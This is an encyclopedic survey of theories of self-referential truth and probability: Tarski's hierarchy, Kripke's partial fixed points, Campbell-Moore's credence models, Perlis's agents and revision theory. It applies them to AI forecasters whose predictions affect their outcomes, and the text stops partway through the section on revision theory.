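# Theories of self-referential truth for AI systems that predict themselves

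## Predictions that refer to themselves

A theory of self-referential truth is an account of what value, if any, to give a sentence about its own truth. The best-known such sentence is the liar, "This sentence is not true", which philosophers have known since antiquity and which leads to a contradiction whether one counts it as true or as not true. The puzzle has a counterpart in probability, because a person or an AI system that makes predictions can face questions about those same predictions, and some of these questions have the structure of the liar. Most of the theories began as accounts of truth, and logicians later adapted them to credence, the probability that an agent assigns to a sentence. Computer scientists interested in AI systems that reason about themselves have since added their own theories.

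The probabilistic puzzle can be stated without formal logic. A forecaster must announce the probability that a light will turn on. A circuit reads the announcement and turns the light on exactly when the announced probability is below 1/2. The forecaster knows how the circuit works and honestly announces its credence. Announcing 0.3 turns the light on, so 0.3 is too low. Announcing 0.9, or even exactly 1/2, leaves the light off, so both are too high.

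Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, use the term response function for the rule that connects a prediction to its outcome. Here the response function r gives the chance of the event for each prediction p that the forecaster might make. For the light:

r(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and r(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

A prediction is correct when p = r(p). Such a value is a fixed point, since applying the rule leaves it unchanged. The light has none. The function r only ever gives 0 or 1, so only 0 and 1 could be fixed points, and r(0) = 1 while r(1) = 0. A prediction of this kind, about an event that happens exactly when the agent's credence in it is below a threshold, is self-defeating. (Which credence is the most reasonable for a forecaster who cannot be correct is a further question, on which philosophers disagree.)

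Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised epidemic with the same structure. Policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 1/2, and many cases follow exactly when they do not impose it. No forecast from 0 to 1 is correct. A forecaster can still correctly say what will happen if the policy makers act and what will happen if they don't, and Boeken and colleagues work out when such conditional forecasts are well defined. The forecaster of the light could likewise say that it will be on if the announcement is below 1/2 and off otherwise, but this only describes the circuit and does not provide a single correct number to announce.

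### Fixed points and continuity

Reversing the circuit makes the light turn on exactly when the announced probability is at least 1/2, so r(p) = 0 for p < 1/2 and r(p) = 1 for p ≥ 1/2. Now 0 and 1 are both fixed points, and a forecaster who announces either one is right. Predictions about events that happen exactly when the agent's credence reaches a threshold are self-fulfilling. The problem is that they have more than one correct answer, and nothing in the set-up favours one over the other. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) adapts an example from William James in which a man stuck in the Alps must jump a chasm, and his chance of making the leap equals his confidence that he will. Every credence from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point.

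A third circuit contains a random element and turns the light on with chance

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

Announcing a higher probability still makes the light less likely to turn on. An announcement of 0.2 gives it a 0.78 chance of turning on, and an announcement of 0.8 gives it only a 0.42 chance. The only correct prediction is 0.5625, the solution to p = 0.9 − 0.6p. This doesn't settle whether a forecaster who starts at another value and keeps revising would reach it. Bowen discusses a similar case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which Alice's insecure boss promotes her with chance 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get the promotion. The fixed point in that case is 0.5.

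An inverse relation between prediction and outcome is therefore not enough to rule out a correct prediction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, argued that a correct public prediction exists whenever the response function is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the one-dimensional proof. The difference r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if r is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct prediction. The first circuit has no correct prediction because its response function jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2 and so never equals p.

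A continuous response function can have more than one correct prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who see the prediction decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function in this example is smooth and has three fixed points, at 1/10, 3/5 and 9/10. There is exactly one fixed point if any change in the prediction changes the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The circuit with slope −0.6 meets this condition.

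Many everyday cases are plausibly continuous. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an inflation forecast as moving the true probability part of the way towards the forecast, and a near-certain election forecast as moving it back towards 1/2, because confident supporters stay at home. The first light lacks a fixed point because its threshold is unrealistically sharp. A real circuit has some noise, and with enough noise to smooth out the jump, a fixed point reappears close to 1/2. Noise does not solve the problem for sentences, because anyone can write "below 1/2" and mean exactly that.

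### Self-reference in a formal language

Most work on credence avoids the problem by assigning credences only to propositions that do not themselves involve the agent's probabilities. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, call such a notion of probability "typed". An agent that reasons about its own mind or other minds needs a less restrictive notion. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives the example "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief". To express this, a language has to generalise over all the sentences that Billy might have credences in. The natural way to do that is to treat a phrase like "has probability at least 0.7" as a predicate that applies to sentences, just as "is even" applies to numbers. Any language with such a predicate and enough arithmetic also allows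 self-reference.

Logicians assign every formula of the language its own whole number, its code. An operation on formulas, such as putting a number in place of a variable, then becomes a calculation on codes, which a theory of arithmetic can describe. Let φ(x) be any formula that expresses a property of the sentence with code x. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence produced by putting the number n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. Let m be the code of the formula φ(d(x)), and let ψ be the sentence φ(d(m)), produced by putting m in place of x in that formula. By the definition of d, d(m) is the code of ψ. So ψ expresses that the sentence with code d(m), which is ψ itself, has the property φ.

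This is the diagonal lemma. In the usual notation, where ⟨ψ⟩ stands for the code of ψ, it reads: for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that one can prove

ψ ↔ φ⟨ψ⟩

in any theory that extends first-order arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. The sentence ψ contains no word like "this", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes that it is not self-referential in a strict sense. For the purposes of proof it behaves as if it were.

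### The liar and Tarski's theorem

The property to feed into the lemma is truth. The logician Alfred Tarski held that any adequate definition of truth must yield every instance of what is now known as the truth schema:

φ ↔ T⟨φ⟩, for every sentence φ,

where T is the predicate "is true". The sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for everything else one can write in the language. It is hard to think of a more innocent principle.

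However, applying the diagonal lemma to "is not true" gives a liar sentence λ for which λ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩ is provable (¬ means "not"). The truth schema gives λ ↔ T⟨λ⟩. Together they imply T⟨λ⟩ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩, a contradiction. Any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains the truth schema for its own sentences is therefore inconsistent, which is Tarski's theorem. A consistent theory of this strength cannot define its own truth. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) thinks that this result should not surprise anyone, because the schema also covers sentences that contain T, and it makes sense only for sentences that already have a meaning.

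Applying the lemma to "is true" instead produces the truth-teller, "This sentence is true". We can count it as true or false without contradiction, but there is no reason to pick either value.

Reasoning about knowledge can lead to contradictions, just as reasoning about truth can. In 1963 Richard Montague proved that a contradiction follows from four weaker principles about what is knowable, including that everything knowable is true and that this principle is itself knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the proof using the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone". A designer who wants an agent to reason about its own knowledge therefore cannot avoid the contradiction just by leaving the word "true" out of the agent's language.

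### From the liar to the light

Now let the property be "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2", where "my" refers to a particular agent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence π that is true if and only if the agent's credence in π is below 1/2. Bowen calls such a sentence the Probabilistic Liar. If the agent's credence in it is 0.3, the sentence is true, and an agent who can see this has reason to raise the credence to 1. At 1 the sentence is false, and the agent has reason to lower the credence to 0. The credence and the truth value keep changing in response to each other, as they did with the light. The response function is also the same, including its jump, but there is no noisy circuit between the credence and the sentence to smooth the jump out.

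The parallels are less exact in the other cases. "My credence in this sentence is at least 1/2" corresponds to the truth-teller, and like the reversed light it has fixed points at 0 and 1. The circuit with the fixed point 0.5625 has no counterpart in a theory whose only values are true and false, since it depends on values in between. That is one reason to hope that probability allows more self-reference than truth does, though the first light shows that values in between are not enough by themselves.

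The liar also differs from the light in a way that matters for every theory that follows. The liar sentence is only about its own truth value, so a theorist can say it has no truth value, and no observation could contradict this. The light, however, either turns on or stays off, and anyone in the room can see which once the forecaster has announced a number. Similarly, π is a claim about the agent's psychology, so if the agent's credence is in fact 0.3, π is true. A theorist can still say that the agent should have no definite credence, or an unusual one, but this leaves open what the light will do in response to such an agent.

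### Tarski's hierarchy

Tarski's remedy was to divide the language into levels. The bottom language, L0, has no truth predicate. L1 has a predicate for truth in L0, L2 has one for truth in L0 and L1, and so on, with each truth predicate applying only to sentences of lower languages. The liar sentence would need a truth predicate that applies to a sentence containing that same predicate, so no level contains it. The same construction works for probability, as Campbell-Moore explains. Sentences in L0 cannot mention probabilities, sentences in L1 can mention the probabilities of sentences in L0, and so on upward.

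Under this remedy, an agent that predicts itself can no longer ask the question at issue. Suppose the agent's level-1 credences apply to plain sentences about the world, such as "the light turns on", and its level-2 credences apply to those sentences and also to sentences about level-1 credences. If its level-1 credence that the light turns on is 0.3, and the circuit reads that number, then at level 2 the agent can work out that the light will certainly turn on. There is no contradiction, because the circuit did not read the level-2 credence. But if the circuit reads the level-2 credence instead, the agent needs a third level to describe what will happen. At every level, the sentences to which the agent assigns a credence can mention only credences of lower levels. The agent can therefore ask about credences it has already formed at those levels, but never about the credence it is forming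 in answer to the question.

The hierarchy also excludes many harmless statements. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, while Jones asserts that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. The hierarchy cannot allow both assertions, because each would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet they are ordinarily unproblematic, and become paradoxical only if everything else Jones has said on the subject is true and exactly half of Nixon's other statements about it are false. Campbell-Moore gives a similar example about credence, in which a candidate named Smith says he has no high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today, unaware that he will be the next Prime Minister. Whether his sentence is circular depends on the election result, so no rule of grammar could have excluded it beforehand.

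The approach still has defenders. *A new defense of Tarski's solution to the liar paradox* addresses the usual objections, including that natural language has a single truth predicate rather than an endless series of them. In AI, a kind of stratification is common practice. The logician Thomas Bolander, of the Technical University of Denmark, explained why in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Most researchers, he said, now represent knowledge with a modal operator, a piece of grammar that works like "not" and cannot produce self-referential sentences. This avoids the paradoxes and often reduces the computation needed. Bolander suspects that agents may not lose much by this restriction. Children learn to reason about what someone knows about the world at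 around four, and about knowledge of such knowledge at around seven or eight, and even adults seldom go beyond three or four levels. This is fair evidence that a few levels suffice for most social reasoning. The light is a different case because it requires only one level of self-prediction, and an agent whose forecasts affect the world can encounter the same problem without ever stating anything like the liar sentence.

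Four other responses keep circular sentences in the language and change something else. Kripke's theory of partial fixed points builds up a truth predicate in stages and leaves sentences like the liar in a truth-value gap, neither true nor false. The revision theory of truth starts from an arbitrary hypothesis about which sentences are true, re-evaluates it repeatedly, and identifies the sentences whose values stop changing. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Paul Christiano and three co-authors, proposes a probabilistic reflection principle, under which a language contains its own probability function and an agent can know its own credences to any precision short of exactness. The fourth response uses machine models, namely reflective oracles and logical inductors. Reflective oracles may answer at random when a probability falls exactly on the threshold in question.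 Logical inductors, presented in *Logical Induction* (2016) by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, keep refining their probabilities for all sentences, including sentences about those probabilities.

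## Kripke's partial fixed points: leaving some sentences without a value

Tarski's hierarchy fixes the level of every use of "true" in advance. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) instead proposed a single truth predicate for the whole language, including the sentences that contain it, and left it undefined for some of them. The overview *Kripke on Truth* ranks the paper as the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's.

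Kripke motivates the theory by imagining someone who is learning the word "true". The learner is told only to call a sentence true when they would assert it, and to deny that it is true when they would deny it. Someone who asserts "Snow is white" can then assert "'Snow is white' is true". If the learner finds out that a newspaper printed that second sentence, they can assert "Some sentence in the newspaper is true", and then call this sentence true as well. The instruction settles most sentences that contain "true", but there is no reason to expect it to settle all of them.

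### Strong Kleene logic

A partial truth predicate T is true of some sentences (its extension), false of others (its antiextension) and undefined for the rest. Kripke needed rules for compound sentences whose parts may lack a value, and he mostly used those of the logician Stephen Kleene, known as strong Kleene logic. The negation of a true sentence is false, the negation of a false one is true, and the negation of an undefined one is undefined. For "or" and "and" the order of the parts does not matter:

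| The two parts | φ or ψ | φ and ψ |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | true | true |
| true, undefined | true | undefined |
| true, false | true | false |
| undefined, undefined | undefined | undefined |
| undefined, false | undefined | false |
| false, false | false | false |

A compound sentence has a value whenever the parts that already have values are enough to determine its value. For example, an "or" sentence is true if one part is true, even if the other part has none. "Some x is F" works like a long "or", and "every x is F" like a long "and". "If φ then ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ". Kripke insisted that "undefined" is not a third truth value, just as a function that gives no result for some inputs does not give a new kind of number for them.

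### Four sentences, round by round

The construction repeats one step. Given some interpretation of T, evaluate every sentence in the language by the Kleene rules. Then put the sentences that came out true in the new extension of T, and those that came out false in the new antiextension. In round 1, T is undefined for everything. Take these four sentences:

- S1: 2 + 2 = 4.
- S2: S1 is true.
- S3: S2 is true or S3 is true.
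- S4: S4 is not true.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | true | true | true | true |
| S2 | undefined | true | true | true |
| S3 | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| S4 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

S1 does not contain "true", so it gets its value from arithmetic at once. S2 gets a value only after T applies to S1. S3 refers to itself in its second half, which is still undefined in round 3, but S3 becomes true in that round because its first half is true. Under the stricter "weak" rules, on which any undefined part makes the whole compound undefined, S3 would never get a value. S4, the liar, could become true only after it had become false, and false only after it had become true, so it never gets a value.

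No round ever withdraws a verdict. The table of Kleene rules shows why: wherever a compound has a value despite an undefined part, it keeps that value when the part becomes true or false. More information about T can fill gaps, but it cannot turn a true sentence false or leave it undefined. Write Φ for the step, and (E, A) for an extension and antiextension. Then

if E ⊆ E′ and A ⊆ A′, then Φ(E, A) is contained in Φ(E′, A′),

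where containment applies to extension and antiextension separately. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The first interpretation of T is empty, so the second contains it. Applying Φ to both shows that the third contains the second, and so on.

Some sentences need more than a finite number of rounds. Consider the endless series "S1 is true", "'S1 is true' is true" and so on, and a sentence stating that everything in the series is true. Each member gets its value in some finite round, but no finite round covers them all. Kripke therefore pools the verdicts of all the finite rounds into a single interpretation and carries on from there, pooling again whenever necessary. This cannot add verdicts forever, because the sentences of the language form a set and each can get a value only once. Eventually a round adds nothing, and Φ(E, A) = (E, A). At this fixed point φ and T⟨φ⟩ have the same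 status for every sentence φ: both true, both false or both undefined. (For a language that contains arithmetic, no computer program could list all the results.)

The fixed point reached from the empty interpretation is also the least fixed point. Every fixed point contains the empty interpretation, and because Φ is monotone, applying it to both preserves this containment. The fixed point stays the same while the empty interpretation grows round by round, so the growing interpretation always stays inside the fixed point. Any sentence with a value in the least fixed point therefore has the same value in all the others. Kripke calls such sentences grounded, and his definition was the first exact one of an idea that philosophers had used informally.

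The round in which a sentence gets its value can depend on the facts, unlike a sentence's level in Tarski's hierarchy. In one of Kripke's examples, Nixon's aide Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Suppose Dean has also said something plainly true about Watergate. Nixon's assertion is then false, and if everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false too, Dean's assertion becomes true one round later. But if neither has said anything else about Watergate, both assertions stay undefined in the least fixed point.

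### Other fixed points and the definition of "paradoxical"

The construction can also start with some sentences already assigned truth values. Suppose T is true of the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", and undefined for everything else. The truth-teller then comes out true in the next round, and the construction continues as before to a larger fixed point in which it is true. Starting with the truth-teller false leads to a fixed point in which it is false. The liar can't have either value in a fixed point, because if it were true it would also be false, and vice versa. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point, so the truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical.

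In *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, Walsh (2024) discusses another example, "This sentence is either true or not true". It has no value in the least fixed point, is true in some larger ones and is false in none. The compound "The truth-teller is true or its negation is true" has the same pattern of possible values. Kripke calls a sentence intrinsic if some fixed point gives it a value and doesn't conflict with any other fixed point on the value of any sentence. Walsh's example is intrinsic. The compound is not, because any fixed point that makes it true must also make the truth-teller true or false, and some other fixed point gives the truth-teller the opposite value. Walsh proves that "grounded" and "paradoxical" can be defined purely in terms of the values a sentence could or must have, but "intrinsic" cannot.

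Kripke thought the least fixed point was probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept of truth, but he did not insist on it and regarded the fixed points as a set of tools. The larger fixed points matter for an agent that predicts itself because they distinguish questions with several acceptable answers from questions with none.

### From truth to credence

Kripke remarked that one might treat belief as a predicate of sentences by evaluating each sentence at many possible worlds, though he thought this would raise considerable philosophical difficulties. Campbell-Moore carries out a version of this for probability. Each world in her models settles all the plain facts and has a set of weights that add up to 1. The weights represent how likely an agent in that world would consider each world to be the actual one. The construction starts with T and the probability predicate undefined,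 then evaluates every sentence at every world in repeated rounds.

The new rule covers sentences of the form "the probability of φ is at least r". At a world w, such a sentence is

- true if the worlds where φ is already true have a total weight of at least r, by the weights of w;
- false if the worlds where φ is already false have a total weight of more than 1 − r;
- undefined otherwise.

"φ has probability at least r" is false when φ could not reach probability r even if it became true at every world where it is still undefined. Suppose φ is true at one world, false at another and undefined at a third, and each has weight 1/3. Then "at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" is undefined, because the answer depends on the third world. At the fixed point, the probability of φ is a range from the weight of the worlds where φ is true to 1 minus the weight of the worlds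 where φ is false. This range is a single number when the worlds where φ is undefined have no weight, so grounded sentences get ordinary probabilities. The rule is monotone, so Kripke's argument for a least fixed point still applies.

### A model with three worlds

Campbell-Moore illustrates the weights with an urn of 90 balls: 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red. Someone draws a ball at random and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, the agent gives all its weight to that world. In the blue and red worlds, it gives a weight of 1/2 to each of those two worlds.

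In round 1, "The ball is blue" gets its value at each world. In round 2, "My credence that the ball is blue is exactly 1/2" becomes true at the blue and red worlds and false at the yellow one. In round 3, the agent's certainty about that credence becomes true as well. Adding π, the sentence that is true if and only if the agent's credence in π is below 1/2, gives the following results at the least fixed point:

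| Sentence | Yellow world | Blue world | Red world | Credence if told "yellow" | Credence if told "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is blue | false | true | false | 0 | 1/2 |
| My credence that the ball is blue is 1/2 | false | true | true | 0 | 1 |
| π | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The ball is blue or π | undefined | true | undefined | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
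| The ball is blue and π | false | undefined | false | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |

Under the rule, π becomes true at a world if the worlds where π is already false have a total weight of more than 1/2, and false if the worlds where π is already true have a total weight of at least 1/2. At the start π has no value anywhere, so both weights are 0. Neither condition is met, so π never gets a value, and the agent's credence in π is the whole range from 0 to 1. For the mixed sentences, the colour of the ball can narrow this range.

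No larger fixed point gives π a truth value in this model, because the agent is always certain of its own weights. All the worlds it considers possible have the same weights, so π must have the same status at all of them. The agent's credence in π would then be 1 if π were true and 0 if π were false, the opposite of what π requires in each case. So π is paradoxical in Kripke's sense. The self-fulfilling sentence "My credence in this sentence is at least 1/2" also gets the range from 0 to 1 at the least fixed point, but larger fixed points give it credence 0 or 1, as with the reversed light.

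An agent that is mistaken about its own credences can have a definite credence in π without paradox. For example, if there are two worlds and the agent at each is certain that it is in the other, there is a fixed point where π is true at the first world and false at the second. At the first world, the agent's credence in π is 0, so π is true there, but the agent is certain that its credence is 1.

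### What the range means for the light

"The light turns on" is a plain sentence about the world, so it has a value at every world and always gets an exact probability. Campbell-Moore's models instead avoid the paradox of the light because none of them contains an agent that is certain both of how the circuit works and of its own credences. No exact credence would be correct for such an agent.

A self-defeating prediction gets a range only if we treat the predicted event as if it were the sentence π. Campbell-Moore (2016) draws this parallel in her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability*, using a version of the Alice example in which the insecure boss promotes Alice exactly if her credence that she will be promoted is not at least 1/2. But what happens to Alice if her credence is the whole range from 0 to 1?

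Whether Alice is promoted depends on the wording of the boss's rule. Campbell-Moore finishes the models with a step Kripke suggested, called closing off, which declares false every claim of the form "φ is true" or "the probability of φ is at least r" that is still undefined at the fixed point. This gives an ordinary model without gaps, though some sentences still have only a range as their probability. "The probability of π is not at least 1/2" is then true, because the lower end of π's range is 0, so a boss who promotes Alice unless her credence is at least 1/2 promotes her. But "The probability of π is below 1/2" is false, because the upper end is 1, so a boss who promotes her only if her credence is below 1/2 does not. For exact credences the two rules are the same. A range avoids the contradiction, but it gives the forecaster no number to announce, and predicting the light requires knowing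 how the circuit handles ranges.

Ranges also break some of the usual laws of probability. The liar sentence λ has no value at any world, and under the Kleene rules neither does "λ or not λ". This tautology therefore gets the range from 0 to 1, although coherent credences would give it probability 1. The thesis also develops a variant that uses supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true if it is true under every permitted way of filling in the missing values. The agent's state is then a set of ordinary probability functions. Philosophers already use such sets, called imprecise probabilities, for agents with little evidence. Campbell-Moore sees this variant as a new argument for them because, unlike single probability functions, they extend easily to self-referential sentences.

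### Introspection and the infinitary rule

An introspection principle says that an agent who has a credence is certain that it has it. In the language of these models, the obvious formulation has two parts:

- if the probability of φ is at least r, then it has probability 1 that the probability of φ is at least r;
- if the probability of φ is not at least r, then it has probability 1 that the probability of φ is not at least r.

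The sentence π makes this pair inconsistent with the axioms of probability. Campbell-Moore proposes putting the truth predicate into the "if" part. The second principle then begins "if it is true that the probability of φ is not at least r", and the first changes in the same way. Both revised principles hold in every model in which the agent is certain of its own weights. The strategy comes from the philosopher Johannes Stern, who argued that we should use the truth predicate, and not principles about necessity or belief, to move between a sentence and its name.

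The change matters for π, whose probability after closing off is not at least 1/2. The obvious formulation would require the agent to be certain of this, and so of π itself. The revised principle requires nothing here, because T does not apply to "The probability of π is not at least 1/2", which got its value only from the closing off. Only the second, negative half of the obvious formulation fails in these models, so one could keep the first half. Campbell-Moore rejects this alternative because it is not systematic. Her own version is more uniform but weaker than it looks, because it does not apply to the very credences that caused the trouble.

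She also gives axioms for reasoning about the models and proves them complete, meaning that if a sentence holds in every one of these models where given premises hold, it can be derived from those premises. The proof needs the ω-rule, which allows the conclusion "every number is F" from the infinitely many premises "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on. Without this rule, the axioms could not exclude models of arithmetic that contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. A real agent cannot finish a derivation with infinitely many premises, but it can still use the axioms without the rule, because they are sound without it.

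### Agents that quote their own beliefs

Researchers in AI took up Kripke's theory long before anyone applied it to credences. In 1985 the computer scientist Donald Perlis argued in *Languages with Self-Reference I* that a system that makes mistakes must be able to name its own statements and call them false. Some systems of the time deleted a belief when new information contradicted it. Such a system might conclude that Tweety the bird can fly, learn that she cannot, and keep no record of its error. Perlis wanted a reasoner that could recall having believed something false and conclude that some of its present beliefs may be false too. A hierarchy of languages makes even "John has a false belief" hard to state, because the speaker does not know the level of the belief.

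Perlis replaced the truth schema with

True⟨φ⟩ ↔ φ*,

where φ* is φ with its negations moved inward as far as they will go and every "not True⟨ψ⟩" replaced by "True⟨not ψ⟩". For sentences that do not contain "True", this is the ordinary schema. The change, which Perlis adapted from earlier work by Paul Gilmore on set theory, keeps the schema consistent, and the proof builds up the extension of "True" in stages, as Kripke did. The logic is classical, without gaps. The liar L becomes provable, and so does "L is not true". This sounds odd, but "true" here means "grounded and true", and L is not grounded.

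One of his examples is a robot called Sue. Bill tells her that whatever John said to her about him is a lie, and she answers that John said she could trust what Bill says. Sue would derive a contradiction from the ordinary schema, and anything follows from a contradiction. Perlis's schema lets her conclude that neither statement is true and keep reasoning. Treating Bill's and John's statements as belonging to separate languages would not help, because Sue would have to translate them into her own language to understand them, which would make them circular again.

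Perlis (1988) turned to knowledge and belief in *Languages with Self-Reference II*. He proved that modal operators no longer protect against the paradoxes once a modal language can also express and assert the results of substituting one expression for another, an ability he considered essential to ordinary reasoning about language. He proposed defining knowledge as belief plus truth, where "true" is governed by the 1985 schema and "believed" means "provable from the agent's original theory", and this combination is consistent.

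Perlis did not extend the schema to belief. It would replace "I do not believe ψ" with "I believe not-ψ", so an agent without an opinion on ψ could not recognise that it had none. A consistent agent of this kind also cannot recognise everything it does not believe. Let β be the sentence "I do not believe β", and suppose that the agent believes whatever it can prove, and can prove that it lacks a belief whenever it does. If it can prove β, it can prove both that it believes β and that it does not. If it cannot prove β, it can prove that it does not believe β, which is β itself. He concluded that agents need another, practical way to find out what they do not believe.

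### The weak conditional

Since "if φ then ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ", the conditional is undefined when both φ and ψ are undefined. Even "If the liar is true, then the liar is true" has no value. The language also cannot express the central fact about its own fixed points, that φ and T⟨φ⟩ always have the same status, because "φ if and only if T⟨φ⟩" is undefined whenever φ is. The logician Solomon Feferman wrote in 1984 that in logics of this kind "no sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". This is a serious problem for an agent that makes plans, because planning involves supposing something, working out what follows and recording the result as a conditional.

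A stronger conditional is hard to add. If we counted "if φ then ψ" as true whenever φ is not true or ψ is true, it would be true while both parts were undefined, and it would become false if φ later became true and ψ false. The step would then no longer be monotone, and the argument for a fixed point would fail.

Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, identifies a deeper obstacle, known as Curry's paradox. Let κ be the sentence "If κ is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose that κ is true. Then what it states holds, and together with the supposition this gives 0 = 1. We have now shown that if κ is true, then 0 = 1. But this is κ itself, so κ is true, and therefore 0 = 1. The argument uses the ordinary rules for conditionals and the free exchange of κ and "κ is true", so anyone who keeps the usual rules for combining inferences has to give up one of these two.

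Many of the proposed repairs, including those by Hartry Field, Stephen Yablo and Lorenzo Rossi, let φ and T⟨φ⟩ be exchanged freely but give up the rule that turns a derivation from a supposition into a conditional. Stern keeps the rule and gives up free exchange inside conditionals. On his account, "if φ then ψ" is true at a partial interpretation when ψ is true at every admissible extension of that interpretation at which φ is true. "If the liar is true, then the liar is true" is therefore true, and reasoning from suppositions works in the usual way. At the interpretation chosen as the model of truth, φ and T⟨φ⟩ still have the same value, but they may differ at some of its extensions, so exchanging them inside a conditional can change the conditional's value. This approach seems better for an agent that considers what would happen if it made a certain prediction, because such an agent constantly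 reasons from suppositions and rarely needs to replace a sentence inside a conditional with the claim that the sentence is true.

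## Revision theory: re-evaluating a circular belief step by step

Kripke reached a fixed point by giving up part of classical logic. The revision theory of truth keeps classical logic, so each sentence is either true or not true at every stage, but the stages may never reach a fixed point. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the theory independently and published it in 1982. Gupta and Nuel Belnap's 1993 book is the standard statement of it.

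### Truth as a circular concept

Gupta and Belnap treat the truth schema, φ ↔ T⟨φ⟩, as a definition of "true". The definition is circular, because φ may contain "true". They think a circular definition can still have a clear meaning, because anyone with a guess about what the word applies to can use the definition to revise that guess.

Suppose a club defines a member as anyone who founded the club or whom a member has nominated. This definition uses the word "member", so it doesn't give a list of members by itself. But applying it to any guess at the list produces a new list. If the guess is an empty list, the first application gives the founders, the second adds the people they nominated, and so on. Two outsiders who nominated only each other stay on the list if the original guess included both of them, and stay off it if the guess included neither. The definition therefore settles that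 the founders are members, but not whether these two outsiders are.

For truth, the guess is a hypothesis h, which counts every sentence as either true or not true. The revision rule turns h into a new hypothesis:

φ is true in the new hypothesis exactly when φ holds if "true" applies to just the sentences that h counts as true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* explains that Gupta and Belnap identify the meaning of "true" in a given world with this rule, not with any list of true sentences. They count this as an advantage over Kripke's theory because the plain facts completely determine the rule but are compatible with several of Kripke's fixed points whenever the language contains a truth-teller. In *The Concept of Truth*, Gupta (2026) still defends a distinctive logic of truth, deriving it from the concept's everyday functions and using it to argue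 against deflationism, the view that the concept has only a logical role.

The table starts from the hypothesis that no sentence is true. It shows the results of repeated revision for the liar, the truth-teller, two ordinary sentences, and three sentences (A, B and C) that refer to one another.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | not true | true | true | true | true |
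| "2 + 2 = 4" is true | not true | not true | true | true | true |
| Liar | not true | true | not true | true | not true |
| Truth-teller | not true | not true | not true | not true | not true |
| A: B is true or C is true | not true | not true | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | not true | not true | not true | true | true |
| C: A is not true | not true | true | true | not true | not true |

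A sentence is stable in a revision sequence if its value stops changing from some stage onward. The two ordinary sentences become stable, and their final values do not depend on the starting hypothesis. The liar changes value at every revision, whatever the starting hypothesis. The truth-teller keeps its starting value, so it is stable in every sequence but true in only some.

A, B and C reach the same values within three revisions, whatever values they start with. Ordinary reasoning gives the same values. A is either true or not true, so one of B and C must hold, which makes A true, and therefore B true and C false. In this case the revision theory fits ordinary reasoning better than Kripke's least fixed point, where all three remain undefined because none of them can get a value before another does.

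Each hypothesis gives "true" an ordinary extension without gaps, so every revision uses classical logic. "The liar is true or not true" holds at every stage. So does "If the liar is true, then the liar is true", which has no value under the strong Kleene rules. An agent can therefore reason from suppositions within a stage in the usual way.

In the revision theory, the truth schema connects consecutive stages, so φ holds at one stage exactly when the next stage counts φ as true. The schema fails as an ordinary "if and only if" within one stage, because the liar holds exactly at the stages whose hypothesis counts it as not true. Applied across stages, the schema makes the liar alternate without contradiction. Curry's sentence κ, "If κ is true, then 0 = 1", alternates in the same way. The argument from κ to 0 = 1 fails because it treats κ and "κ is true" as interchangeable within a single stage.

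### Beyond the finite stages

The endless series "2 + 2 = 4", "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" and so on takes the revision process past every finite stage, as it did Kripke's construction. Let E be the sentence that every member of the series is true. From the starting hypothesis in the table, E is not classified as true at any finite stage. Yet E is plainly true, so the revision process should be able to classify it as true.

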